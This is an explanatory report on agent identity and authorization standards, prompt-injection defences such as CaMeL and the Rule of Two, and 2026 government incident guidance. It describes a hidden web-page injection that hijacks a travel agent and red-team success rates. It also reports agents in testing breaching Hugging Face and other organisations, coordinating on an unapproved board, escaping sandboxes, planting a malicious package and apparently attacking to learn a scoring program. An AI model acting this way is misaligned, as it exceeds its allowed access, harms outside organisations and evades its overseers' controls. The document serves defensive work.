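*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project mainly covers identification, which gives the agent a name; authentication, which proves that a caller really is that agent; and authorization, which decides what the agent may do. The public had until 2 April to comment on the draft's many questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last only for one task, and how to prove afterwards that a person authorized a given action. CAISI separately requested advice on agent security that same winter.

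The proposed scope covered agents that a company runs on its own systems for office work, security analysis or software development. It excluded agents from unknown outside sources.

There were over 600 formal responses, according to the abstract of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk by NIST's digital identity lead, Galluzzo (2026). At another conference he put the number at around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He said that standards are normally much more mature by the time the NCCoE starts a project of this kind. More respondents favoured adapting the existing standards than starting afresh. The NCCoE decided to cover consumers' agents as well as companies' own.

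The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, also wrote in its reply to CAISI that users and agents expect fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* used the comments to describe five bad habits in early agent deployments. People share their passwords with agents, give them permanent keys, grant them overly broad access, run them under human users' accounts, and rely too much on approval prompts. Two months later, Booth (2026) set out the tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

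The NCCoE plans demonstrations for companies and for consumers, followed by a practice guide in NIST's SP 1800 series with example designs, build details and lessons from its laboratory. Practice guides are voluntary and show approaches that work with available products. The project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis, so the work may still change.

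### What the tenets require

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* condenses the ten tenets into a few requirements. Every agent must have its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access must be minimal, temporary, and revocable. A person must take part in higher-stakes decisions. The rules on what the agent may do must be separate from its own decisions about what to try, and access decisions must be deterministic, so the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. The agent's actions must be recorded in a tamper-evident log that it cannot alter.

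Organisations are supposed to apply the tenets according to the risk of the agent's transactions, where it runs, and the data and tools it can use. That suits guidance that has to cover both a shopping assistant and an agent in a bank. A baseline built on the tenets would have to set exact limits, such as how long a permission may last for each class of agent.

### Booking a trip

Suppose an employee in Berlin asks her company's agent to book a return flight to Lisbon for 12 to 14 May, for no more than €400.

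The agent needs an identity before it can do anything. A stored password would be another secret to protect, so the company uses SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a framework for giving running software a cryptographic identity. When the agent's process starts, a local program from SPIRE, an implementation of SPIFFE, checks facts about the process, such as its system account and container image. If the facts match a registered entry, SPIRE issues the process a short-lived certificate containing the agent's name. The certificate shows other systems which software is calling them. It carries no information about the employee or her trip, and the agent keeps the same certificate if a hostile web page takes over its decisions.

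The employee's authority reaches the agent through OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether one app may use an account held with another. She signs in to the company's authorization server and approves the trip. The server checks the agent's certificate and issues an access token, a signed message that the agent can present to the travel service. The agent never sees her password. Ordinary OAuth tokens often carry only a broad label such as "manage bookings", but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests can describe one transaction. In readable form, the token might contain:

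```
ON BEHALF OF   employee 4172
ACTING         travel agent, session 88
VALID AT       travel.example only
MAY            search flights; book one return ticket
CONDITIONS     passenger: employee 4172
               Berlin–Lisbon, 12–14 May, at most €400
KEY            fingerprint of the agent's public key
EXPIRES        15 minutes after issue
```

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that when an agent does a task for one employee, its token name both the employee and the agent. The agent can then do only what both are allowed to do, and both names appear in the logs. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business as a whole, so Thakker would run it under its own identity alone. It could read the whole queue but change only how tickets are routed and labelled.

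Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a cryptographic key. The agent's runtime generates a key pair and sends the public key when it requests the token. With every later request, it uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the request's address and type, the time and a one-off identifier. The travel service checks the signature against the key named in the token. A thief who finds the token in a log file cannot use it without the private key. DPoP does not help when an attacker controls the agent, because the runtime then signs the attacker's requests.

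The agent searches for flights, and the model proposes one at €380. Before the request leaves the company, a policy engine compares the passenger, route, dates and price with the approved trip and allows the booking. If the model had proposed a €520 fare, the engine would have refused it or checked with the employee. The engine also has to count bookings, because a token that allows one ticket will still pass validation if the agent presents it again. The AuthZEN specification standardizes how the software that blocks or forwards requests asks a policy engine for its decision.

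Once the confirmation arrives, the engine marks the permission as used and the authorization server cancels the grant. The token may still work for a while, since many services check only its signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it. The 15-minute limit keeps that period short, and the engine can refuse further calls in the meantime. Thakker warns about refresh tokens, which software uses to obtain new access tokens. If one is stored beside a short-lived token, the agent effectively holds a long-lived secret.

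The company also has to remove the agent's identity when it retires the agent. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, lists identities left behind by retired agents among the main risks it identifies. Booth and colleagues suggest that SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting accounts across many systems, could handle the removal.

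### Where current technology falls short

NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet every tenet, and the NCCoE project is meant to close that gap. Its August post and the February questions show what makes this difficult.

| Demand | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| An identity of the agent's own | SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0, for agents inside a company | A reliable way for a public website to recognise a consumer's agent |
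| A trace to whoever launched the agent | Tokens that name the user and the agent | A settled way to carry this through a chain of agents |
| Minimal access | Rich Authorization Requests | Wide use, since broad roles remain common |
| Temporary, revocable access | Short-lived tokens limited to one service | Wide use, since many agents still carry permanent keys |
| A person's decision when stakes are high | Approval prompts | A standard for when and how to ask |
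| A trustworthy record | Logs outside the agent's control | An agreed way to record what the agent intended |

Consumers' agents are the hardest case. A company can refuse to run an agent that has no identity of its own, but it cannot control which agents its customers run at home. If a customer gives an agent her airline password, the airline may see only an ordinary login. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at credentials that bind agents to their users, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

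If the travel agent asks a hotel agent for help, the hotel agent should get less authority than the travel agent has, and the hotel should still be able to see that the request began with the employee. Two emerging standards, Transaction Tokens and WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), are meant to carry this information between systems. Until they are settled, developers can pass the same token along as a shortcut, but Thakker points out that the token could then be stolen from any system on the route.

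Habit is the main obstacle to temporary access. NIST considers narrow, dynamically issued tokens possible today, and says people use permanent keys because they are in a hurry to get an agent working. A baseline could therefore require short-lived credentials for company agents now, and leave the harder parts of the consumer case until the standards exist.

### The same trip with a hostile web page

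Suppose the agent reads the conference website to find out when the event starts. An attacker has hidden a paragraph on the page saying that travellers must register their flight with the "event desk" by changing the contact address on their airline account to one that the attacker controls. If the agent makes the change, the attacker can request a new password and take over the account.

In a careless deployment, the agent is logged in as the employee. The model treats the attacker's paragraph as part of its task and proposes the change. The request reaches the travel service through a valid session belonging to someone who is entitled to edit her own account, so the service makes the change. The agent is a confused deputy, because it has used its authority on behalf of an attacker who had none. Every identity check succeeds, and the log records that the employee changed her address.

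Under the tenets, the model may still be fooled in the same way, but the request fails. Biometric Update reports that stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent, and deterministic access decisions. The travel example shows why each of these measures needs the others.

- Delegation gives the agent its own identity and the employee's authority for this trip only. If that authority still covered her whole account, the log would name the right culprit after the damage was done.
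- Least privilege leaves account changes out of the token. If the travel service accepts a token for bookings as permission to do anything, the omission has no effect.
- Separation keeps the rules in a policy engine that the web page cannot edit. In the prompt, the same rules would compete with the attacker's text.
- A deterministic decision compares the proposed action with the list of permitted ones. If another language model made the decision, the attacker could try to persuade that model too.

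An attacker with a more modest aim could still succeed. If the hidden paragraph recommends a particular airline as the conference's "official carrier", the agent may book that airline's €395 flight when a better one costs €210. The policy would allow this booking because the passenger, route, dates and price all satisfy it. Thakker notes that short-lived credentials and proxies do not stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. The company could have the employee confirm the final choice on a screen that shows the price and two alternatives.

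Credential proxies, which the previous section recommended for keeping keys out of the sandbox, can become confused deputies. A proxy that attaches the company's key to every request the agent sends will also attach it to the attacker's request. If all the company's agents share that key, no one can tell from the travel service's log which agent was responsible. Thakker recommends treating the proxy like any other powerful component, with a separate identity for each agent behind it, minimal permissions and a list of approved destinations.

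### Why the decision belongs outside the model

Government tests show why it is risky to skip most of these controls and rely on a model's resistance to hostile instructions. In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published results for an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does routine jobs with tools such as email while the data contains hidden instructions meant to divert it. The strongest existing attack for the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks against the same agent, and the strongest of those succeeded 81% of the time.

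Both figures describe attacks on the same agent, and they differ because of the effort put into the attack. Some later accounts wrongly present the 11% as the success rate that remains after adding a defence. An assessor who had tried only the published attacks would have concluded that the agent was fairly safe. Repeating the attacks 25 times also raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%.

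Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and the much lower rates Anthropic has since reported for Claude Opus 4.7 suggest progress. But in a later public red-teaming competition that the security firm Gray Swan held with CAISI and its British counterpart, participants successfully attacked every model tested. NIST also considers guardrails within the model insufficient for the new security problems that agents bring.

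Another reason to use a policy engine instead of a model for authorization would apply even if models were much harder to fool. An employer needs to be able to specify who may approve a payment and to change that the same day. With a policy engine, it can change one rule and test the result, whereas with a model it would have to change an instruction and sample the model's behaviour to see whether the instruction works. An auditor can also rerun the engine's decision months later on the same inputs.

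A second model can still watch for suspicious actions that the rules permit, as long as it can only block or escalate them. If it can also grant access, a model is again making the authorization decision.

### The Rule of Two and CaMeL

Two proposals from 2025 go further and restrict how untrusted text can influence an agent's actions. Under Meta's Rule of Two, the simpler proposal, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a single session: it processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision.

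The travel agent has all three, since it reads web pages, sees the employee's details and buys tickets. The company could split the work between two sessions. The first, with no access to her details, reads the web and returns a list of flights. She picks one, and a second session that reads no web pages books it. This prevents the account attack, although she can still choose badly from a list that a hostile page has influenced. The rule is useful because a developer can apply it to a design before writing any code, but it is only a rough guide. An agent that sees nothing private but reads untrusted text and can delete files satisfies the rule and may still do a good deal of damage.

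CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, separates the plan from the data within one task. A privileged model receives the employee's request but none of the web pages. It writes a short program that looks up the conference dates, searches for flights, chooses the cheapest under €400 and books it for this passenger. When a step requires reading untrusted text, a second model with no tools extracts the needed value. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

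The paragraph about the "event desk" reaches only the second model, which at worst returns a wrong date. It cannot add a step that changes the account, because the program was finished before the page was opened. The record of origins lets the interpreter catch subtler attacks. If the policy requires the passenger's name to come from the employee's profile, the interpreter will refuse a name that came from a website.

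CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, against 84% for an agent with no defence, and it used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. The loss of seven percentage points is small for a company that handles payments but may be too much for one that summarises news. The security guarantee covers only the policies someone has written, and it does not prevent the second model from returning a false date. Google released CaMeL's code as a research artefact, not a supported product, so a baseline could hardly require everyone to use it. A standard could instead require the property that CaMeL demonstrates, that text from an untrusted source cannot add an action to the plan.

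NIST mentions a related idea that model providers are working on, in which the user approves a "flight plan" of the agent's actions before it starts. This also reduces the number of approval prompts. It has the same weakness as CaMeL, since some tasks can't be planned until the agent has read something. When an office worker makes an ordinary request like "Do whatever the client's email asks for," whoever wrote the email determines the plan.

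### When nobody knows what the agent will need

Least privilege assumes that someone can list what a task requires, but people usually use an agent because nobody has worked out the steps. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Granting everything the agent might conceivably need would defeat the purpose of the principle.

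Several respondents proposed starting an agent with few permissions and letting it ask for more. SpruceID, a digital identity software company, wants these requests to go to a human approver or another authorised agent. Each request should make sense on its own, so that someone who has not followed the task can judge it and an auditor can review it later. Project Navi proposes a design for coding agents that puts the untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner in three separate containers. This separation means the agent never has to hold the authority it asks for. Permissions take the form of "capability leases", and a person gives informed consent where the design calls for it.

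Suppose the airline cancels the Lisbon flight after the agent has booked it. The agent now needs permission to change a booking, which it doesn't have. It requests a lease to exchange this ticket for another on the same dates, at no more than €400. The company has a standing rule that allows like-for-like exchanges, so the policy engine grants a ten-minute lease without asking anyone for approval. If the only seat left costs €650, the request goes to the employee with the old flight, the new flight and the difference in price.

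The objection is therefore weaker than it looks. Nobody can predict which sites the agent will read, how many searches it will run or whether a flight will be cancelled, but the employer usually knows much more about which outcomes it would accept. It can let the agent freely read public information and search for flights, while tightly limiting its ability to spend money, change accounts and send personal data. Thakker divides permissions in a similar way for agents that manage a company's servers. The agent can propose a change and test the plan, but applying the change requires a separate permission and the same review as a human engineer's change.

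Attackers can exploit an agent's ability to ask for more access. If the agent lacks permission to change the airline account, a hostile page can still cause it to request that permission and give a plausible reason. The approver should therefore see exactly what the request would do, as described by software outside the model, and treat the agent's reasons as unverified. SpruceID's option of sending the request to another agent needs particular care, because the same text might fool both agents. An approving agent would be consistent with the tenets if it could choose only among grants that fixed rules already permit, but not if it had free discretion.

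Permissions for individual actions also do not prevent harm that comes from combining them. The travel agent may legitimately read the employee's calendar, her past trips and the company's list of client meetings. Together these could reveal a merger that none of them discloses alone. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the sensitivity of information that an agent has aggregated, and whether its user is entitled to see the result. Checking each request separately cannot answer either question, because every request is allowed. The policy engine would need a record of what the agent has already read during the session, like the one CaMeL's interpreter keeps for the values it tracks.

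A permission that was right when granted can also become wrong later. Kantara uses the term "identity drift" for an agent whose capabilities change while its level of trust and authorization stays the same. This can happen whenever a company replaces the model behind an agent. The agent keeps its name, certificate and permissions, but the company may have set those permissions after watching a weaker model that never found the less obvious uses of its tools. Task-based permissions limit the problem because they soon expire, but the rules that grant them automatically stay in place, so a baseline should require someone to review those rules whenever the model or its tools change.

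## The 2026 agent incidents and the government guidance around them

NIST's tenets govern the requests that an agent sends to other systems through channels its operator set up. During 2026, agents repeatedly found other channels, mostly while the companies that built them were still training or testing them. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions. The chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga gives that count in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* and thinks the real number is probably over 80.

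Government advice changed over the same months. In May, security agencies told cautious organisations how to introduce an agent at work. By October, US agencies were telling AI laboratories how to shut agents down and when to restart them.

### What six agencies asked of deployers in May

On 1 May 2026, six national cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance for organisations that build, buy or run agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) was the lead author.

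The strictest advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Organisations should also ask whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk.

The agencies explain many of their other recommendations through hypothetical failures. In one, a company has an agent approve purchases, gives it wide access to finance systems, email and contracts, and never reviews those permissions after launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's authority, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. ASD's ACSC and its partners therefore want a central policy point to check the agent's identity and authority at every request, rather than only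 at start-up.

In another example, an insider asks an agent that installs security updates to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent can write anywhere in the file system, so it deletes the logs. Under the guidance, the agent would run in an environment where it could not write to logs, and a person would have to approve any request to delete one. A person would also have to approve other actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

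A company could follow much of the guidance and still not know whether it had done enough, because the guidance contains more than a hundred recommendations without ranking them. They range from least privilege to having agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. The agencies also concede that gaps in current test methods can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, wrote a shorter summary that is easier to check. Before deployment, a company should know who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

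In their May guidance, the agencies anticipated that agents could misbehave without an attacker. They described an agent that turns off security updates to keep a server running, and warned that models may change their behaviour during a test or bypass their instructions. But they recommended sandboxes mainly for testing agents before deployment, and the most serious failure began in a test environment ten weeks later.

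### Three failures during testing

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI later reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that the break-in happened during an evaluation of the agents' hacking skills. The evaluation was supposed to isolate the agents. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…*, August 2026).

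The boundary between the agents and the Internet failed in this case, as did the boundaries between the agents themselves. Accounts of the motive differ. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by the identity-security firm BeyondTrust, reports that the agents were looking for solutions to problems they could not solve, and that OpenAI's researchers blamed training that had rewarded such behaviour. In both accounts, the incentive came from the test itself and no outsider directed the agents.

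Anthropic's failures were different because its test environment had no working boundary. TechRadar reports that the test machines were connected to the live Internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner, while the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model breached three real organisations in tests going back to April. Mythos 5 placed a malicious package in the public Python registry, and the package ran on 15 systems. An agent that has been told every target is simulated can attack a real company while following its instructions, so a more obedient model would not have solved the problem.

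The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied 122 test runs in which agents could, by design, reach more than they were authorised to use. In 10 of those runs, researchers identified 19 actions involving real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The most serious was an attempted supply-chain attack, which tried to compromise an open-source project that other people would then install. It failed, and the researchers found no evidence of real-world harm. The test's rules set the limit that the agents crossed, but the network did not enforce it, just as a prompt can tell an agent to write only in one folder without preventing it from writing elsewhere.

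The frequency of such events is hard to estimate. Lebanon24 mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500, whereas AISI's figures imply about one run in twelve. The two rates come from different tests, probably with different thresholds for what counts as an incident, and both include only incidents that somebody noticed. One of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the tip went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred over the summer.

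More organisations were also affected than the number of disclosures suggests. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. In the same article, Bernard Montel of the security firm Tenable objects to calling the agents "rogue" because the word deflects blame from the people responsible. His objection is fair in Anthropic's case, where people connected the machines to the Internet and wrote in the prompt that they had no Internet access.

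### The British advice of August

The NCSC first responded on 4 August with a statement about tests on the open Internet. It warned of unauthorised actions and what it called human-like deceptive behaviour, according to the UK Defence Journal. On 20 August it published practical advice, which it described as interim until formal guidance replaces it. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* explains that the advice is for people who design and operate agents' environments in organisations of any size.

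An operator should start by deciding how much autonomy the task needs. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes three levels, in which an agent only makes suggestions, acts with a person's approval, or acts alone. The more freely an agent acts, the stronger the surrounding controls have to be. The operator should then work out what could go wrong with the agent's prompts, tools, networks and services, and should not rely on the safeguards built into the model or the agent framework.

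Most of the controls the NCSC recommends, such as refusing network connections by default and giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, are familiar from coding sandboxes and NIST's tenets. The NCSC also advises separating the machines that execute the agent's actions from supporting systems and from the service that runs the model. It warns that agents can discover weaknesses in how their own controls are configured and may escape through them, a reason that was much less prominent in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports this warning.

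Two recommendations address problems that became apparent that summer. An organisation whose agent contacts other people's systems should make it easy for the owners to tell where the activity comes from. That would help a victim find the right company to call, although an agent that has escaped its environment may no longer carry identifying information. The organisation should also be able to halt its agents immediately. Harshil Parikh of the security firm Checkmarx says in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that "someone has to be able to stop it immediately, without a meeting." If necessary, the organisation should cut the agents' network access and their connection to the model. Disconnecting the model stops new tool calls, but programs that the agent has already started can keep running, so an operator may need to do both.

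Press accounts differ on when the NCSC considers a sandbox necessary. Professional Security reports that the NCSC advises organisations always to use a robust one, while Infosecurity Magazine limits that advice to higher-risk deployments. The difference matters little in a blog post, but in a baseline it would determine whether thousands of ordinary office agents comply.

### The ten practices of October

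On 16 October, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for managing incidents during the training and testing of agents. The document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), calls AI agents "SI agents", following the government's new terminology. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes it as the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agentic AI, but this overlooks the May guidance, which the NSA and CISA also co-wrote.

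The practices centre on a new term, the "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident an AI system is the source. The two overlap when an agent breaks into another company's systems. A control incident can also involve an unauthorised payment or a message to an outsider. The tip to the Philadelphia police would count if nobody had told the model to send it.

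Where possible, each run should use single-use infrastructure, so that an agent cannot find notes, stored passwords or scheduled programs left by an earlier one. Agents running at the same time could still communicate in unintended ways, so operators should also restrict them to intended channels. Network access should go through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of approved addresses where possible.

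NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to pay particular attention to two ways an agent could get beyond their control: copying a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, or running a model where nobody is monitoring it. Someone with the weights can run the model on other machines without the original restrictions. An operator can change a stolen password but cannot recall a copy of the weights.

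To supplement technical controls, agents should also receive clear and accurate instructions about the scope of their task. Anthropic's case shows the danger of an operator describing an environment that doesn't exist.

These practices are advice and would need rewriting before they could serve as a baseline. The phrase "where possible" lets an operator skip the approved list without saying why. Lawyers from Epstein Becker Green, writing in National Law Review, nevertheless expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. If courts take that view, a laboratory may have to explain why a strict list was not possible.

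### Monitoring the agent and protecting the monitors

Operators should define each agent's boundary and scope, then monitor four layers: the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. Anthropic's misconfigured tests show why monitoring one layer is not enough. The model's text would have referred to a simulated target, the harness would have recorded an ordinary tool call, and the host would have shown the expected kind of program running. But the network traffic would have shown that the target was on the public Internet.

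The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys, such as a false password or an unused server, planted where no legitimate task would lead. Any contact with one suggests that an agent has got past its boundary, even if nobody knows how. Canaries produce few false alarms, but they catch only the agents that come across them.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson interprets the October practices as a warning against relying on AI alone, but the sentence he quotes is about using both people and AI systems to test controls before deployment. His interpretation has better support in the advice on investigations, which is that people should verify the key facts and models from a different family should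 check the analysis. A model from the same family might share the blind spots of the one under investigation.

An AI monitor reads text that the agent has produced, and this text may manipulate the monitor. Prompt injection usually comes from an outsider, but here it would come from the agent. The agencies therefore recommend treating a monitored model's outputs as possibly containing exploits aimed at the monitor. They also recommend that operators attack their own monitors in tests and prevent agents from accessing or interfering with monitoring processes and logs. The May guidance had already recommended removing agents' write access to logs, and the October guidance extends this protection to the software that reads them.

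Independent auditors should assess the controls as well, although outside evaluation doesn't guarantee safety. TechRadar reports that the Israeli testing firm Irregular was evaluating the agents in several of the incidents. Critics also say OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. Those firms may know more about investigating a break-in, but the laboratories also need people who can interpret a model's reasoning and training, so an audit could use both.

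### Evidence, shutdown and restart

After an incident, investigators have to reconstruct what the agent did and whether similar agents did the same. Operators should preserve the model's weights, earlier versions saved during training, the test environment and the logs, as far as the investigation requires. The logs need reliable timestamps and protection against tampering. They should include actions that a control blocked, because a run of blocked attempts can reveal what the agent was trying to do before it succeeded. Sandboxes that block a write without logging it, as Linux does by default, would lose this evidence.

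Keeping so much material conflicts with privacy. An agent's prompts, tool results and reasoning may contain customers' names, messages or medical details, particularly after deployment. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile evidence retention with their privacy and data-minimisation duties before an incident occurs. An operator could keep full text only for flagged activity, as the first section suggests for the hospital. If it waits until after a breach to decide, it will be tempted to keep everything.

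Part of the response should be automatic, with software shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents without waiting for a person. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover monitor outages and tampering. An agent would then stop when its monitor fails, even if it has done nothing wrong. This wastes some computing time, but it removes any advantage an agent could gain from disabling the monitor.

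Stopping the agent doesn't remove what it has left behind. The operator should revoke every credential the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments and close any route the agent could use to return, such as a hidden communication channel.

The advice on restarting is the most useful part for drafting a standard, because an assessor can check most of it. The operator should rebuild the environment from verified copies of the weights, harness, container images and tool settings, and fix or report the flaws the agent exploited. It should then confirm that the monitors, logs, network list, permissions and shutdown mechanism all work, and show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions. It should also record who decided to restart and what risk remains.

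A script that replays the agent's recorded actions is a fair test of the repair. But the next agent may take a different route, so an operator still needs new attacks to test the boundary as a whole.

If a model trains on an incident and still receives a good score, the training reinforces the misbehaviour. If the operator penalises only the visible signs, the model may learn to misbehave less visibly. The agencies call a restart that avoids both problems "training-safe recovery". They do not specify a method, which is reasonable for a young field but means that an assessor has nothing to measure yet.

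Under the practices, senior leaders should allow a run to start or resume only if they are satisfied with the risk. This makes someone responsible, but the practices set no maximum level of risk, so two companies could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

The last three practices concern reporting. A laboratory should tell everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including organisations the agents only passed through on the way to another target. It should meet its legal duties to report, and may also send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. Where appropriate, it should then disclose the incident publicly as early as feasible. By these standards, Australia's 84-day wait was long. The UK's AI minister has said that rules on reporting AI incidents are likely to form part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, so some of these practices may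 become law there.

### What changed between May and October

In May, the agencies told organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly". By August, the NCSC was warning that agents could find weaknesses in their controls. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA advised operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

This expectation leaves less room for configuration mistakes. An administrator who leaves an unneeded network route open can often fix it before an outside attacker notices. An agent inside the environment may try thousands of actions in an afternoon, and may use the open route if it helps with its task. The operator therefore has to test the settings before the run starts. Periodic audits, which the May guidance recommends for privileges and identities, would come too late for an agent that finishes its work in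 an hour.

The October practices also give much more attention to restarting an agent than the May guidance does. The May guidance includes rolling an agent back to a version that behaved well, and it recommends plans for recovering from an agent's "compromise", a word that suggests an attacker. The October practices also call for proof that containment works before the agent runs again. They treat the test environment as a source of danger to outsiders, whereas the May guidance treats it mainly as a way to protect the real system.

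The change is partly due to a different audience. The May guidance advises deployers to keep agents away from risky work, but a laboratory that measures hacking ability has to give its agents such work. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA says the October practices are especially for unreleased, cutting-edge agents with reduced safeguards. A scheduling assistant with ordinary safeguards is much less likely to probe its sandbox, so "frequently" does not apply to every agent. The design rule is still relevant to ordinary agents, because the NCSC gave a milder version of the same warning to organisations of every kind and a scripted test of the settings takes little effort.

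### The practices applied to the Hugging Face breach

The following table applies six of the controls to the July breach. The last column lists the evidence an assessor would need before accepting that each control works.

| Control | Failure in July | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Network access only through a monitored gateway | Agents in an environment meant to be isolated reached the Internet | A script that tries unapproved connections from inside and fails every time, with each attempt in the gateway's log |
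| Communication between agents only through intended channels | About 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board | A list of every place where one agent can write and another can read, and a test of each |
| Monitoring of the model, harness, host and network | OpenAI identified its agents as the probable attackers four days after Hugging Face's disclosure | The time of each alert, who or what received it, and the response |
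| Automatic shutdown, with a pause for similar agents | About 700 agents joined an attack that continued into a third day | Drill results showing the time from the first alert to the last action of any agent |
| Retention of evidence | No general failure, since METR could count agents and messages in August | Protected, timestamped logs that include rejected actions, and a sample run that someone has reconstructed from them |
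| Verified containment before restart | The isolation on which the test relied had not held | A replay of the July actions in the rebuilt environment, followed by new attacks |

No single control would have been enough. A working gateway would probably have prevented the break-in, but not the agents' use of a shared board inside the test environment. Hundreds of agents were coordinating in a way nobody had planned, so an alert at that stage would have revealed a near-miss worth investigating.

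The four days in the monitoring row need some caution because they run from a public disclosure to a conclusion about responsibility, and OpenAI may have noticed parts of the activity earlier. The evidence column therefore lists the time of each alert as evidence to request. If a company announces only the date of its final conclusion, outsiders can't tell whether the monitors failed or nobody acted on their alerts.

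### Objections to the October practices

Mitiga's executive argues that the practices are written from the laboratories' point of view and leave out the victims. Hugging Face, Services Australia and the other organisations listed as affected were not training or evaluating an agent when one reached them. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and says only that it "may also apply" to those that deploy them.

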